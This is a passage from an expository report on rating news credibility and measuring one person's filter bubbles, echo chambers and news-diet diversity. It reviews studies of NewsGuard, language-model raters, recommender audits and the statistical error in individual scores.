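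An honest report would state the coverage first: "We have ratings for half of what you read. Of that half, 10% came from outlets rated below 60." It could add that the share of all reading from such outlets could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, depending on how the unrated half would score.

NewsGuard's criteria suit a publisher with owners, authors and a corrections page. Chatbots need a different kind of rating because a chatbot may answer one question accurately and the next one badly. An assessor who has the text of the answers could compare them with a database of known false claims, and do the same with transcripts of creators' videos. This method would miss false claims that aren't yet in the database.

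### How far raters agree

In 2023, Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes Media, and then combined them into a single list of 11,520 websites. Yang and Menczer (2023) report in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* that the six sets were highly consistent with one another. In research on large groups of people, the choice of rater should therefore seldom change the overall result.

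A high correlation between raters is less reassuring for an assessment of one person. Suppose two raters each rank 1,000 sites by credibility. They give 980 the same rank but swap the other 20 in ten pairs, with the members of each pair 500 places apart. The rank correlation between the two lists is still 0.97. If the 20 disputed sites are obscure, hardly anyone will notice. If they include a national television channel that supplies half of someone's news, that person's score could depend almost entirely on which rater the assessor chose.

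Long lists of sources contain many easy cases, which raise the correlation between raters. For example, almost any rater will place Reuters above a site that sells miracle cures. The disputes are about outlets in the middle, or outlets with a large and loyal audience. Agreement also doesn't prove that the raters are right, since they may share assumptions about what good journalism looks like.

### The charge of political bias

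InfluenceWatch records that several right-of-centre critics have accused NewsGuard of favouring traditional newspapers and of bias against conservative outlets. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), similarly wrote in December 2024 that the company "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

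NewsGuard denies this, arguing that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no "liberal" or "conservative" way to post corrections, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. Its early ratings offer some support. News Literacy Matters' *What is NewsGuard and how does it work* (2019) noted that Fox News had a green mark despite failing three of the nine criteria.

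The argument about corrections works well for the corrections criterion and the four transparency criteria, which are worth 37.5 points in total and which analysts can largely check by looking at the site. The other 62.5 points depend more on judgement, for example about whether a story is "egregiously misleading" or a headline deceptive. Analysts also choose which articles to examine, and both their choices and their judgements could be unintentionally biased.

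In Yang and Menczer's data, left-leaning American sources tend to have higher expert ratings than right-leaning ones. Biased raters would produce this pattern, but so would fair raters if the right-leaning sites on the list published more falsehoods. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from the raters.

Ordinary people from both parties provide one such standard. Yang and Menczer cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which participants' ratings of news sources followed their politics, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. This is evidence against a large overall bias, though particular outlets could still be rated unfairly.

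Wenzel Neves and colleagues found a sharper split when they compared MBFC's factual ratings of 27 US outlets with survey data on trust. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats, 0.77 for Independents and −0.47 for Republicans, though the Republican correlation was not statistically significant. This suggests that many Republicans would get a report that gives low scores to the outlets they trust most. It doesn't show that MBFC is wrong, because people can trust an inaccurate outlet.

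### The US government and NewsGuard

Advertisers also use NewsGuard's ratings to decide where to advertise, which led the government to get involved. In November 2024, Ferguson accused the company of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, the FTC demanded extensive records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications since 2018. It said it was investigating whether anyone had colluded to withhold advertising from publishers, which could break competition law. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages.

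The FTC also approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In February 2026, NewsGuard sued, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which openly sides with NewsGuard, links the FTC's actions to a complaint by the conservative broadcaster Newsmax about its score.

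The FTC withdrew its demand in April 2026. It told the court that it no longer needed the records, because three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, had accepted similar restrictions. These groups may not direct advertisers' money based on views about journalistic standards or the accuracy of news reporting unless the advertiser explicitly asks. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* welcomed the withdrawal but noted that these restrictions, and the condition on Omnicom, remained in force.

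Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction that month because, according to the company's lawyer, it had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges also questioned its lawyer about the harm at a hearing on 6 October 2026.

These proceedings concern competition law and free speech, so they won't settle whether the ratings are fair. But they are relevant to the claim that an assessment could present credibility as "objective data". NewsGuard's account of its criteria repeatedly uses the phrase "in NewsGuard's judgment", and Techdirt defends the company by arguing that its business is expressing opinions. That NewsGuard gave an outlet 57.5 points is an objective fact, but whether the outlet deserves that score is a matter of judgement. A report that names the rater and lists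 the failed criteria lets readers distinguish the fact from the judgement.

### Language models as raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have tested whether language models could extend them to more sites. In the 2025 version of their study, Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. They instructed the models to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if the site was unfamiliar.

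For the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between models but only 0.50 between models and human experts. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, checking one model's ratings against another's provides little independent confirmation.

The models were least helpful for obscure sites, where an assessor would need them most. Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to give a rating, especially for less popular sites, while smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Compared with the expert ratings, seven of the nine favoured left-leaning sources. Telling a model to answer as a political independent reduced this bias.

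Loru and colleagues gave three models the text of 2,302 outlets' homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable. But GPT-4o mini also classed 33% of the reliable outlets as unreliable, so a person who read a broad mix of reliable outlets might wrongly be told that a third of their sources were unreliable. All three models made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning outlets.

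The keywords the models gave for their decisions suggest that tone influenced those decisions. The models associated reliable outlets with terms such as "neutral language", and unreliable ones with "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". They might therefore overrate a site that invents stories in a calm style and underrate a sensational but accurate tabloid. A homepage also shows little about how an outlet corrects its errors.

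A 2026 test by Wenzel Neves and colleagues found higher correlations. Ratings from Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B correlated with MBFC's factual ratings at 0.80 to 0.84 for 27 American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for 20 German ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with Yang and Menczer's 0.50, which came from thousands of sites and a different set of expert ratings. The models may also have been reproducing ratings from their training data, since two of the three sometimes named MBFC or AllSides in their explanations.

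A model may not know an outlet even if it is popular in its own country. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam tested nine models on the country's 20 most popular outlets. Again, larger models often refused, while smaller ones were more prone to invent information. Developers of a Japanese assessment would need to test models on Japanese outlets themselves.

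Models that can search the web should do better, because they can look up an unfamiliar site instead of relying on memory. But greater general ability may not be enough, since Yang and Menczer found that larger models were not consistently more accurate or less biased. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* proposes a more structured method of asking a model a series of questions based on professional fact-checkers' criteria and combining the answers. An assessor could start with questions whose answers are easiest to verify, such as who owns the site and when it last published a correction, and have the model link to the page where it found each answer.

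## Measuring filter bubbles and echo chambers for one person

Diversity, slant and credibility scores describe what is in a person's information diet. Toriumi and Yamamoto also want an assessment to show how far filter bubbles and echo chambers have "afflicted" the person, which requires knowing what produced the diet. Algorithms create filter bubbles, and the people someone associates with create echo chambers. A narrow diet alone is not evidence of either, since some people like reading about one thing.

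### What the algorithm changed

Suppose three people each see 100 political posts in a week, and 90 of each person's posts lean right. To measure the algorithm's effect, an assessor needs to know how many would have leaned right without personalisation:

| Person | Right-leaning posts shown | Right-leaning posts without personalisation | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 0 |
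| B | 90 | 55 | +35 |
| C | 90 | 97 | −7 |

Only B is in a filter bubble. A and C follow mostly right-leaning accounts, and the algorithm slightly widened C's feed. They may be in echo chambers, but turning off personalisation wouldn't help either of them.

Some tools omit this comparison. The browser extension Read Across the Aisle is billed as providing "a visual representation of your filter bubble", but it displays the user's most-read news sites. Someone who types in the same three addresses every morning would see a "filter bubble" even though no algorithm selected those sites.

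Theorists have begun to distinguish filter bubbles from echo chambers formally. *Logics of Filter Bubbles* (Li and Yan, 2026) defines a "bubble" as a like-minded group that is far from everyone else, and a "filter bubble" as a bubble that a personalised feed forms or preserves. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of definitions and measures, sets two conditions for a filter bubble. The views in the person's feed must vary little, and the platform must choose items mainly because they match the person's own views. An assessor can check the first condition from a record of the feed. The second depends on the platform's ranking rule, which outsiders can usually infer only by experiment.

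### Comparing a feed with its chronological version

Several social networks let users switch from a personalised feed to one that shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first, so these two feeds are the easiest to compare. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared them on X, formerly Twitter, using 1,120 test accounts over 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 personas, which combined census demographics with a political type from a Pew survey. It read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account browsed both the personalised "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed.

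X's For You feed contained more political, toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than the Following feed. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, but showed right-leaning accounts less left-leaning content than their Following feeds did. By this comparison, X's algorithm narrowed the political diet of right-leaning accounts and showed left-leaning accounts more content from the other side. Since one platform had opposite effects on different users in the same month, an assessor can't assume that a platform's average effect applies to a particular person.

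The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of a larger pool of posts with the effect of a different order. An assessor could partly separate the two effects by first comparing only the posts from followed accounts.

A chronological feed isn't a neutral reference diet either. It reflects the user's choice of accounts, favours whoever posts most often, and varies with the time of day. If someone follows only conspiracy theorists, their chronological feed will be full of conspiracy theories, and an algorithm that adds a few football clips will appear to diversify it.

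To compare one person's algorithmic and chronological feeds, a browser extension could save the first 50 posts of each whenever the person opens the site. After a month, the assessor would have dozens of pairs, each captured at the same moment. The assessor could instead switch the person between feeds from week to week. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of Twitter, compared the two timelines by only observing users for a control week and then intervening for two weeks. Switching can also show how the person behaves on each feed, but with only one person, a big news event in the second week could look like an effect of the algorithm.

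A third possible reference is what the user says they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with one that ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents appeared in 34% of the political tweets in the engagement-based timeline and 33% in the preference-based one. The figure fell to 17% in a variant that favored the less hostile tweet when users liked two equally. This reference suits the proposers' definition of informational health as the state a person aspires to. But it requires the person to rate posts, and people may ask for a feed as one-sided as the one they have.

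### Test accounts that copy a person

YouTube has no simple chronological equivalent of its recommendations, so researchers have used automated accounts instead. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started from the real viewing histories of American desktop users. For each chosen user, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube would learn the same preferences for each. Then they split up:

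- One bot kept watching what the real person had watched.
- One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the sidebar's top 30.
- One picked at random from the homepage's top 15.

After another 60 videos, the researchers compared how partisan the videos had been:

preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

Suppose the real person's videos average 0.20 on a scale where higher numbers are more right-wing, and the videos from the top recommendations average 0.12. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 0.08, so the recommendations were more moderate than the person. If the recommended videos had averaged 0.30, the result would be −0.10, and the algorithm would have been pushing towards partisan content.

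Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran this for 125 users, 32 with mostly centrist histories and 93 who had watched varying amounts of far-right video. On average, all three kinds of recommended path were less partisan than the user's own, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long far-right history.

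This is strong evidence against YouTube pushing these viewers to the right in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence about what they would have watched without recommendations, because earlier recommendations probably shaped the real viewing histories that the bots copied.

Chance variation makes this design difficult to use for an individual assessment, although it seems ideal because it starts from one real person. Bots with identical histories still get different recommendations, so the researchers repeated the experiment up to three times per user and averaged over many users. An assessor with a single client would have to run many copies of the bot to find out whether a gap of 0.08 is larger than the usual difference between identical bots.

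*PersonaAct*, the January 2026 study of Chinese video platforms, comes closest to an audit of one individual. It recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos, used an automated agent to interview them about what they liked and why, and trained a model to imitate each of them. The models then used new accounts. After 800 videos on Bilibili, the number of categories in each run of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one person's model and 40% for the other's.

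The model then reversed its behaviour for 400 videos to measure how hard it was to escape the filter bubble. It quickly skipped videos that the real person would have watched for a long time, and vice versa. For the first person on Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of recommendations to 6.25%, and music performances appeared near the top of the list.

The imitations were rough, however. For the first person, the model's predicted viewing time was wrong by 5.1 seconds on average, while that person's median viewing time was 5.0 seconds. For the second, the average error was 19 seconds and the median was 7.3. It is also unclear why recommendations narrow on a fresh account, since a platform may show newcomers a wide range of videos to learn what they like. To attribute the narrowing to a person's tastes, an assessor would need to compare the account with a second fresh one that watched videos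 at random. The escape test needs a control too, because recommendations would differ somewhat between two successive runs even if behaviour stayed the same.

Researchers can also use test accounts to check whether a platform treats people differently because of who they are. Morosini and colleagues varied the age, gender or location in the profiles of some accounts that shared a persona. These changes made little difference on average across all personas, but they made a difference for particular personas more often than expected by chance, sometimes in opposite directions.

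Feeds from a panel of other people are a poor substitute for the person's own feed. Split Screen, a tool described in The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*, displayed what Facebook showed to groups such as Trump voters, Biden voters, men and women. The Markup warned that these feeds did not necessarily represent what any particular user would see.

### Comparing what was shown with what was chosen

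Another approach is to record the items a platform offers and the ones the person picks. Robertson and colleagues did this for Google Search in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, which they later published in *Nature* in 2023. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the search results on their screens. The researchers also recorded which results people followed, and which sites they visited overall, whether or not they came from Google. They then calculated the difference between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat, using the site scores based on Twitter sharing, which run from −1 to +1:

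| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results shown | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The two groups differed more in the sources they chose than in the sources Google showed them. In 2018, about 2% of the results pages that the average participant saw included at least one unreliable news site, while such sites made up about 3% of the average participant's overall news visits. Just 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to unreliable sites.

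These results suggest that personalised search was not creating large political filter bubbles, but they don't include a comparison with unpersonalised results. People's choice of search terms also affects what they see. Someone who types "election fraud proof" will get different pages from someone who types "election results certified", even if Google knows nothing about either of them. When Robertson and colleagues accounted for people's search terms and demographics, the small partisan differences in what Google showed largely disappeared.

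An assessor could add the missing comparison for one person with little effort. Whenever the person searches, a browser with no history could run the same search from the same location at the same time. Any consistent difference between the two results pages, beyond the random variation between two browsers with no history, would come from personalisation.

Recommendation logs can't support as strong a conclusion. Park proposes that auditors keep preference, exposure and consumption in separate layers and state with each result which claims the logs can't support. Clicks in that study's news app were less varied than the recommendations, but the app may have chosen those recommendations based on the person's earlier clicks.

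The designs differ in how practical they are for one user:

| Design | Can one user run it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised and chronological feeds | Yes, where the platform offers both | The chronological feed reflects whom the user follows |
| Search from a clean browser | Yes | Covers only search, and people choose their own search terms |
| Results shown and results chosen | Yes, with an extension | Doesn't show what personalisation removed |
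| Bots that copy the user's history | Possible, but expensive | Needs many repeats, and platforms may forbid it |
| Bots that imitate the user | Experimental | The imitation may be poor |

No design in the table covers a whole information diet. A result such as "X's algorithm moved your feed 12 points to the right" applies to one platform during one period, so a person who uses five platforms would need five tests.

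### Like-minded sources and contacts

The simplest measure of an echo chamber is the share of a person's feed that comes from people and outlets on their own political side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023) calculated this share for all active adult US Facebook users. A Facebook classifier scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its followers or members. Users above 0.5 counted as conservative and everyone else as liberal. Friends, pages and groups counted as liberal at 0.4 or below, as conservative at 0.6 or above, and as neither if they scored in between.

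This works reasonably well for a large population but can give absurd results for people near the middle. A user at 0.49 counts as a liberal, so a friend at 0.61 is on the other side despite being only 0.12 away, while a friend at 0.02 is like-minded despite being 0.47 away. If the classifier scored that user at 0.51 instead, every like-minded source would become an opposing one.

The measure also doesn't distinguish an echo chamber from a filter bubble. In 2020 the feed consisted largely of posts from friends, pages and groups, ranked by Facebook, so a high share of like-minded content could come from the user's connections, the ranking, or both.

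Network measures look at the connections directly. Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, and the External-Internal index is a common way to quantify it:

EI = (E − I) ÷ (E + I)

The E-I index is (E − I) ÷ (E + I), where E is the number of contacts who differ from the person and I is the number who are similar. A person with 15 contacts on their own side and 5 on the other scores (5 − 15) ÷ 20 = −0.5. The index runs from −1, when all contacts are similar, to +1, when all differ.

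An assessor should compare that −0.5 with the score the person would get by choosing contacts at random from the people available. If three-quarters of the town votes the same way as the person, the random score would also be about −0.5. A minority voter in the same town with half their contacts on each side would score 0, even though they have far more like-minded contacts than random choice would give them.

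### How a change of tolerance changes the answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues offer a stricter definition. A person is in an echo chamber if three things are true:

1. The views of every "neighbour", meaning every account whose posts the person can see, lie within a small distance ε of the person's own.
2. The person has at least a minimum number of neighbours, γ.
3. The items in the person's feed come from those neighbours.

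Take a person at 0.70 on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), who sees posts only from five contacts, at 0.60, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The result depends on the values that the assessor picks for ε and γ:

| Tolerance (ε) | Minimum neighbours (γ) | Contacts within the tolerance | Echo chamber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 5 | 4 of 5 | No |
| 0.15 | 6 | 5 of 5 | No |

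The person is the same in each row. In the second row, the contact at 0.85 takes them out of the echo chamber, even though that contact agrees with them about almost everything and is more extreme. The definition is also fragile because it depends on every contact. Someone with 500 like-minded contacts could stop counting as being in an echo chamber by following one person who votes differently. For a personal report, "four of your five contacts hold views close to yours" is more informative than a yes or no.

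Li and Yan's definition, however, would not count the same people as a bubble, because it requires all members to be within ε of each other. The contacts at 0.60 and 0.85 are 0.25 apart, which exceeds the tolerance of ε = 0.15. The definition also requires everyone outside the group to be further than a second, larger distance from every member, but in a country of millions, somebody outside will almost certainly hold views close to a member's. The definition is useful for reasoning about small, closed networks, but hardly any real person would be in a bubble by it.

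Wang, Liu and colleagues also propose a continuous score, which avoids a yes-or-no answer:

isolation = distance between the person's views and the feed's average + α × variance of the feed

A low score means more isolation, and α sets how much weight the variance gets. If everything in the feed of the person at 0.70 is also at 0.70, the distance and the variance are both 0, and the person is as isolated as possible. But if everything in the feed is at 0.10, the score is 0.60, and the person looks well connected despite seeing only one side. An assessor should therefore report the distance and the variance separately. Both this score and the definition above require the person's own political position, which the assessor would have to ask for or guess.

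Exposure data can't capture every kind of echo chamber. Hartmann and colleagues describe the philosopher Nguyen's definition, in which members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders. Such a person may read opposing newspapers daily and dismiss them. Their reading would look varied, so the only way to detect the problem would be to ask whom they trust. Hartmann and colleagues found that hardly any quantitative research uses this definition.

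### The isolation index and Slate's personal score

The best-known attempt to give people an isolation score began with two economists studying the whole American news audience. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, borrowed a measure from research on racial segregation. (The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the final version in 2011.) For each news site they calculated the "share conservative", the percentage of its visitors who called themselves conservative, leaving out people who called themselves "middle of the road". The isolation index is:

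S = Σ (Cⱼ ÷ C)(Cⱼ ÷ Vⱼ) − Σ (Lⱼ ÷ L)(Cⱼ ÷ Vⱼ)

Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the conservative and liberal visits to site j, Vⱼ is their sum, and C and L are the conservative and liberal totals across all sites. The first sum is the average conservative share of visits for the sites that conservatives visit. The second is the same average for the sites that liberals visit.

Suppose there are only two sites. The first gets 80 visits from conservatives and 20 from liberals, and the second gets 20 from conservatives and 80 from liberals. The conservatives' average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the liberals' is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The index is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, or 36 percentage points. It would be 0 if both groups divided their visits the same way, and 100 if they never visited the same site.

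For the American internet in 2009, the averages were 60.6% for conservatives and 53.1% for liberals, so the index was 7.5 points. This was higher than the index for broadcast television news (1.8) but lower than for national newspapers (10.4), and far lower than for people's neighbourhoods (18.7), families (24.3) or trusted friends (30.3). If these figures are still roughly right, an assessment that records only online news will miss the most segregated part of many people's lives.

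The index is a difference between two groups, so it can't be calculated for one person, but a person's "conservative exposure" can. This is the average share conservative of the sites they visit. Half of the individuals in Gentzkow and Shapiro's browsing data had an exposure between 51% and 61%. Somebody who read only the *New York Times* site had an exposure of 40%, at the 5th percentile, and somebody who read only Fox News had an exposure of 88%, at the 99th percentile.

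In April 2010 the online magazine Slate turned this research into a personal test. In *Escape From the Echo Chamber* (2010), readers clicked a button marked "Profile Me", and a program checked whether their browser had visited the home pages of the news sites in the study. It then showed them how "isolated" they were and how they compared with other Slate readers. According to Munson and colleagues, the program used 112 classified sites. Slate said it saved only the overall score.

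The score could tell a reader whether the sites they visited had politically lopsided audiences. It could not show several other things that the word "isolated" suggests:

- **Whether the sites were slanted.** Slate pointed out that the study assessed a site's readers and not its content.
- **How much the person read.** One visit counted as much as a hundred. Someone who went to Fox News 100 times and to the *New York Times* once would have a conservative exposure of 64% if each site counted once, and 87.5% if each visit did.
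- **Articles reached through links.** The program checked only home pages, so it would miss a person who arrived at every article from Facebook or a search engine.
- **Whether the person met opposing views.** The score took no account of the reader's own politics. A liberal who read only conservative sites would seem very isolated, even though such readers lower the isolation index for the country.
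- **What caused the pattern.** The program had no information about algorithms or friends.

Slate also acknowledged that the test couldn't show what readers thought of what they read. People got credit for reading a columnist they disliked, whether they ended up respecting the argument more or respecting it less.

The neutral point is debatable. It could be 50%, or 57%, which was the average American online news reader's exposure, or 67%, which was the share of conservatives among American adults who called themselves either liberal or conservative. A reader with an exposure between 50% and 57% could be described as slightly right of centre, slightly left of the average news reader, or well to the left of the country.

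### How common the conditions are

The Facebook data give the most complete picture of like-minded exposure on any platform, though they cover only the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources that were neither. Users varied a great deal:

| Share of the feed from like-minded sources | Percentage of users |
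|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 23.1% |
| 25–50% | 25.6% |
| 50–75% | 30.6% |
| Over 75% | 20.6% |

The number of users in an echo chamber depends on how the term is defined. If it means getting at least half of one's feed from like-minded sources, 51% of users were in one. If it means at least three-quarters, about 21% were. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that the worst fears about echo chambers were wrong, but also that people were much more likely to see like-minded sources than opposing ones. Only about a third of users got a quarter or more of their feed from the other side. Most of this material had nothing to do with politics, and a like-minded source might be a relative who posts pet photos. Political content made up 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7%.

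Studies of web browsing also support both readings. Messy Matters' *Popping the Filter Bubble* summarises one that found moderate overall segregation of 0.11, roughly the distance between *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*, but also found that most individuals rarely read articles from the other side. These findings are compatible because people who stick to mildly partisan mainstream sites stay near the centre without crossing it.

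Search engines may make news sites' audiences slightly more politically varied. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) measured how much the political positions of each site's visitors varied, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. These figures describe each site's audience, so one person's own reading could still be very uniform.

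Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 quantitative studies published up to the end of 2023. They counted 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 with mixed results and 26 that found little or no support. They used "echo chamber" to cover filter bubbles as well, so the totals don't show how common each is.

Differences in method explain much of the split between studies that find echo chambers and studies that don't. Studies that map who follows or reposts whom usually find strong clusters. One found that American conservatives on Twitter were 3.8 times as homophilic as liberals, and others found separate "scientific" and "conspiracy" communities on Facebook. Studies that ask people about all their media, including newspapers and television, usually find few echo chambers, because someone who reposts only their own side may still watch the evening news. Because self-reports of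 news use are so unreliable, some of those people may be less well informed about the other side than they say. But repost networks are biased in the other direction, because people read more than they repost and tend to repost what they agree with.

Even on a single platform, the result can reverse depending on which type of connection is measured. One study of Catalan members of parliament on Twitter found segregated communities in their network of relations but not in their network of reposts. On the Chinese platform Weibo, reposting encouraged polarisation while commenting encouraged consensus. An assessment of one person that measured only one type of connection would therefore be incomplete.

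The figure of 76 out of 129 is a count of studies, so it doesn't mean that 59% of people are in echo chambers. Many of the 76 focused on controversial topics or elections, where clusters are most likely, and they generally demonstrate homophily. Homophily is a weaker condition than an echo chamber, because people can have mostly like-minded friends and still see plenty of other views.

The newest experiments haven't settled the question for filter bubbles. *PersonaAct* found substantial narrowing, but it imitated only two people. Morosini and colleagues used far more accounts and found that the direction of the effect depended on the user's politics. Results also vary with how finely items are categorized. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) cites a study in which the filter bubble looked stronger with finer categories, whereas Wang, Huang and Sang found the opposite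 for news recommendations.

Assessors in Japan can use very little of this evidence directly. Hartmann and colleagues included only studies in English, found that the work focused strongly on the United States, and called for more research in countries with several large parties. Instant messaging and short video platforms are also underexplored. Before telling someone in Japan that their feed is unusually one-sided, an assessor would have to find out how one-sided feeds usually are there.

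## From a score to a diagnosis: error, cut-offs and comparison groups

Most of the measures described so far come from research on large groups, where random errors in individual scores largely cancel out. Someone who takes an informational health assessment gets one score, with all its error. A verdict such as "your diet is one-sided" also requires a cut-off, the score at which the result changes from "healthy" to "unhealthy".

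### How much 20 articles can show

Suppose a reader opened 20 political articles last month and 12 of them leaned left, which is 60%. If those articles are a random sample of the person's usual reading, their usual share could be quite different. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. A formula that works well for small samples is the Wilson score interval:

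(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.6), n is the number of articles (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.696 ± 0.235) ÷ 1.192, or about 39% to 78%. So the reader may choose right-leaning articles most of the time, or left-leaning ones nearly four times out of five.

In a study of 5,000 such readers, each person's share would be just as uncertain, but the group's average would be accurate to within about one percentage point.

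If the record is complete, 12 out of 20 is an exact description of what the person read last month. But a verdict on someone's informational health is a claim about their habits, and one month is only a sample of those.

The formula also assumes that each article is an independent choice. In practice, people follow links from one article to the next, or read five reports on the same scandal. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering with the design effect:

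design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of articles per sitting and ρ measures how similar articles from the same sitting are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical in lean). If the reader opened the 20 articles in five sittings of four, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The 20 articles then give only as much information as 8 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 29% and 85%.

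An assessor needs about 96 independent articles, or 240 with this amount of clustering, to reduce the margin of error to ten points either way. Many people don't read that much news online. In *Search engine effects on news consumption*, the median person made 90.5 visits to news sites in about two months, and one in ten made fewer than ten. The average was 271 because a few people made more than 1,000 visits. In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues found a similar average of 264 among 3,354 American adults who had visited at least one news site. All these figures include sport, weather and celebrity news, so the number of political articles would be smaller.

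A longer record reduces sampling error, but it may cover periods when the person had different reading habits. If someone read mostly left-leaning articles until March and mostly right-leaning ones after that, a six-month average across both periods describes neither.

### Why short records look less diverse

Sampling error can push a share up or down, but it pushes entropy down on average. A short record misses some of the outlets a person uses and exaggerates the share of others by chance, and both make the diet look more concentrated. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) includes a proof that the usual formula underestimates entropy by approximately:

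(K − 1) ÷ 2N

The expected shortfall in measured entropy is about (K − 1) ÷ 2N, where K is the true number of categories and N is the number of items recorded. Suppose two people each divide their reading equally among ten outlets. Their true entropy is 2.30 with natural logarithms, which equals ten effective outlets. The first person's record has 20 articles, so the expected shortfall is 9 ÷ 40 = 0.225, which gives an estimate of about 8 effective outlets. The second person's record has 200 articles, so the shortfall is 0.0225 and the estimate is 9.8. An assessor who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the second person has a more varied diet.

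The simplest remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) uses as one of its baselines. It adds (T − 1) ÷ 2N to the result, where T is the number of categories that appear in the record. The first person's record would probably contain about nine of the ten outlets, so the correction adds 0.2 and removes most of the error. It works less well for someone who occasionally reads dozens of small outlets, because T doesn't count the outlets missing from the record.

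### Mistakes in the labels

Classification errors can have the opposite effect, making one-sided readers look more balanced than they are. Suppose software correctly labels 80% of left-leaning articles and 80% of all others. If 90% of a person's political reading leans left, the software will label 74% of it as left-leaning (72 points from correct labels and 2 from mistakes). If the true share is 10%, it will label 26% as left-leaning. A longer reading record doesn't correct this distortion.

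An assessor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation by subtracting 0.2 from the observed share and dividing by 0.6. For the reader with 60% left-leaning articles, this gives a corrected share of 67%. But the correction also widens the interval from 39% to 78% into one from 31% to 97%.

Labelling errors can also make a diet look more diverse than it is. If someone reads only about politics and the software mislabels 20% of the articles, spreading them evenly over four other topics, the entropy version of the effective number is 2.2 instead of 1. Entropy tends to come out too low in a short record, so the two errors may partly cancel out, but an assessor can't rely on that. Scores that apply one rating to a whole website add further labelling errors.

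### Whether the result would be the same next month

Researchers call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results. Long (2025), in *Reevaluating the Stability of Media Use*, sets out the standard definition. Each observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error e, and reliability is the share of the variation between people that comes from true differences:

reliability = Var(T) ÷ (Var(T) + Var(e))

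Zeppelin University's *Neue Publikation in der Communication Methods and Measures* (2019) summarises Michael Scharkow's meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people reported their media use more than once. The average reliability was 0.69 overall, 0.72 for adults and 0.60 for adolescents.

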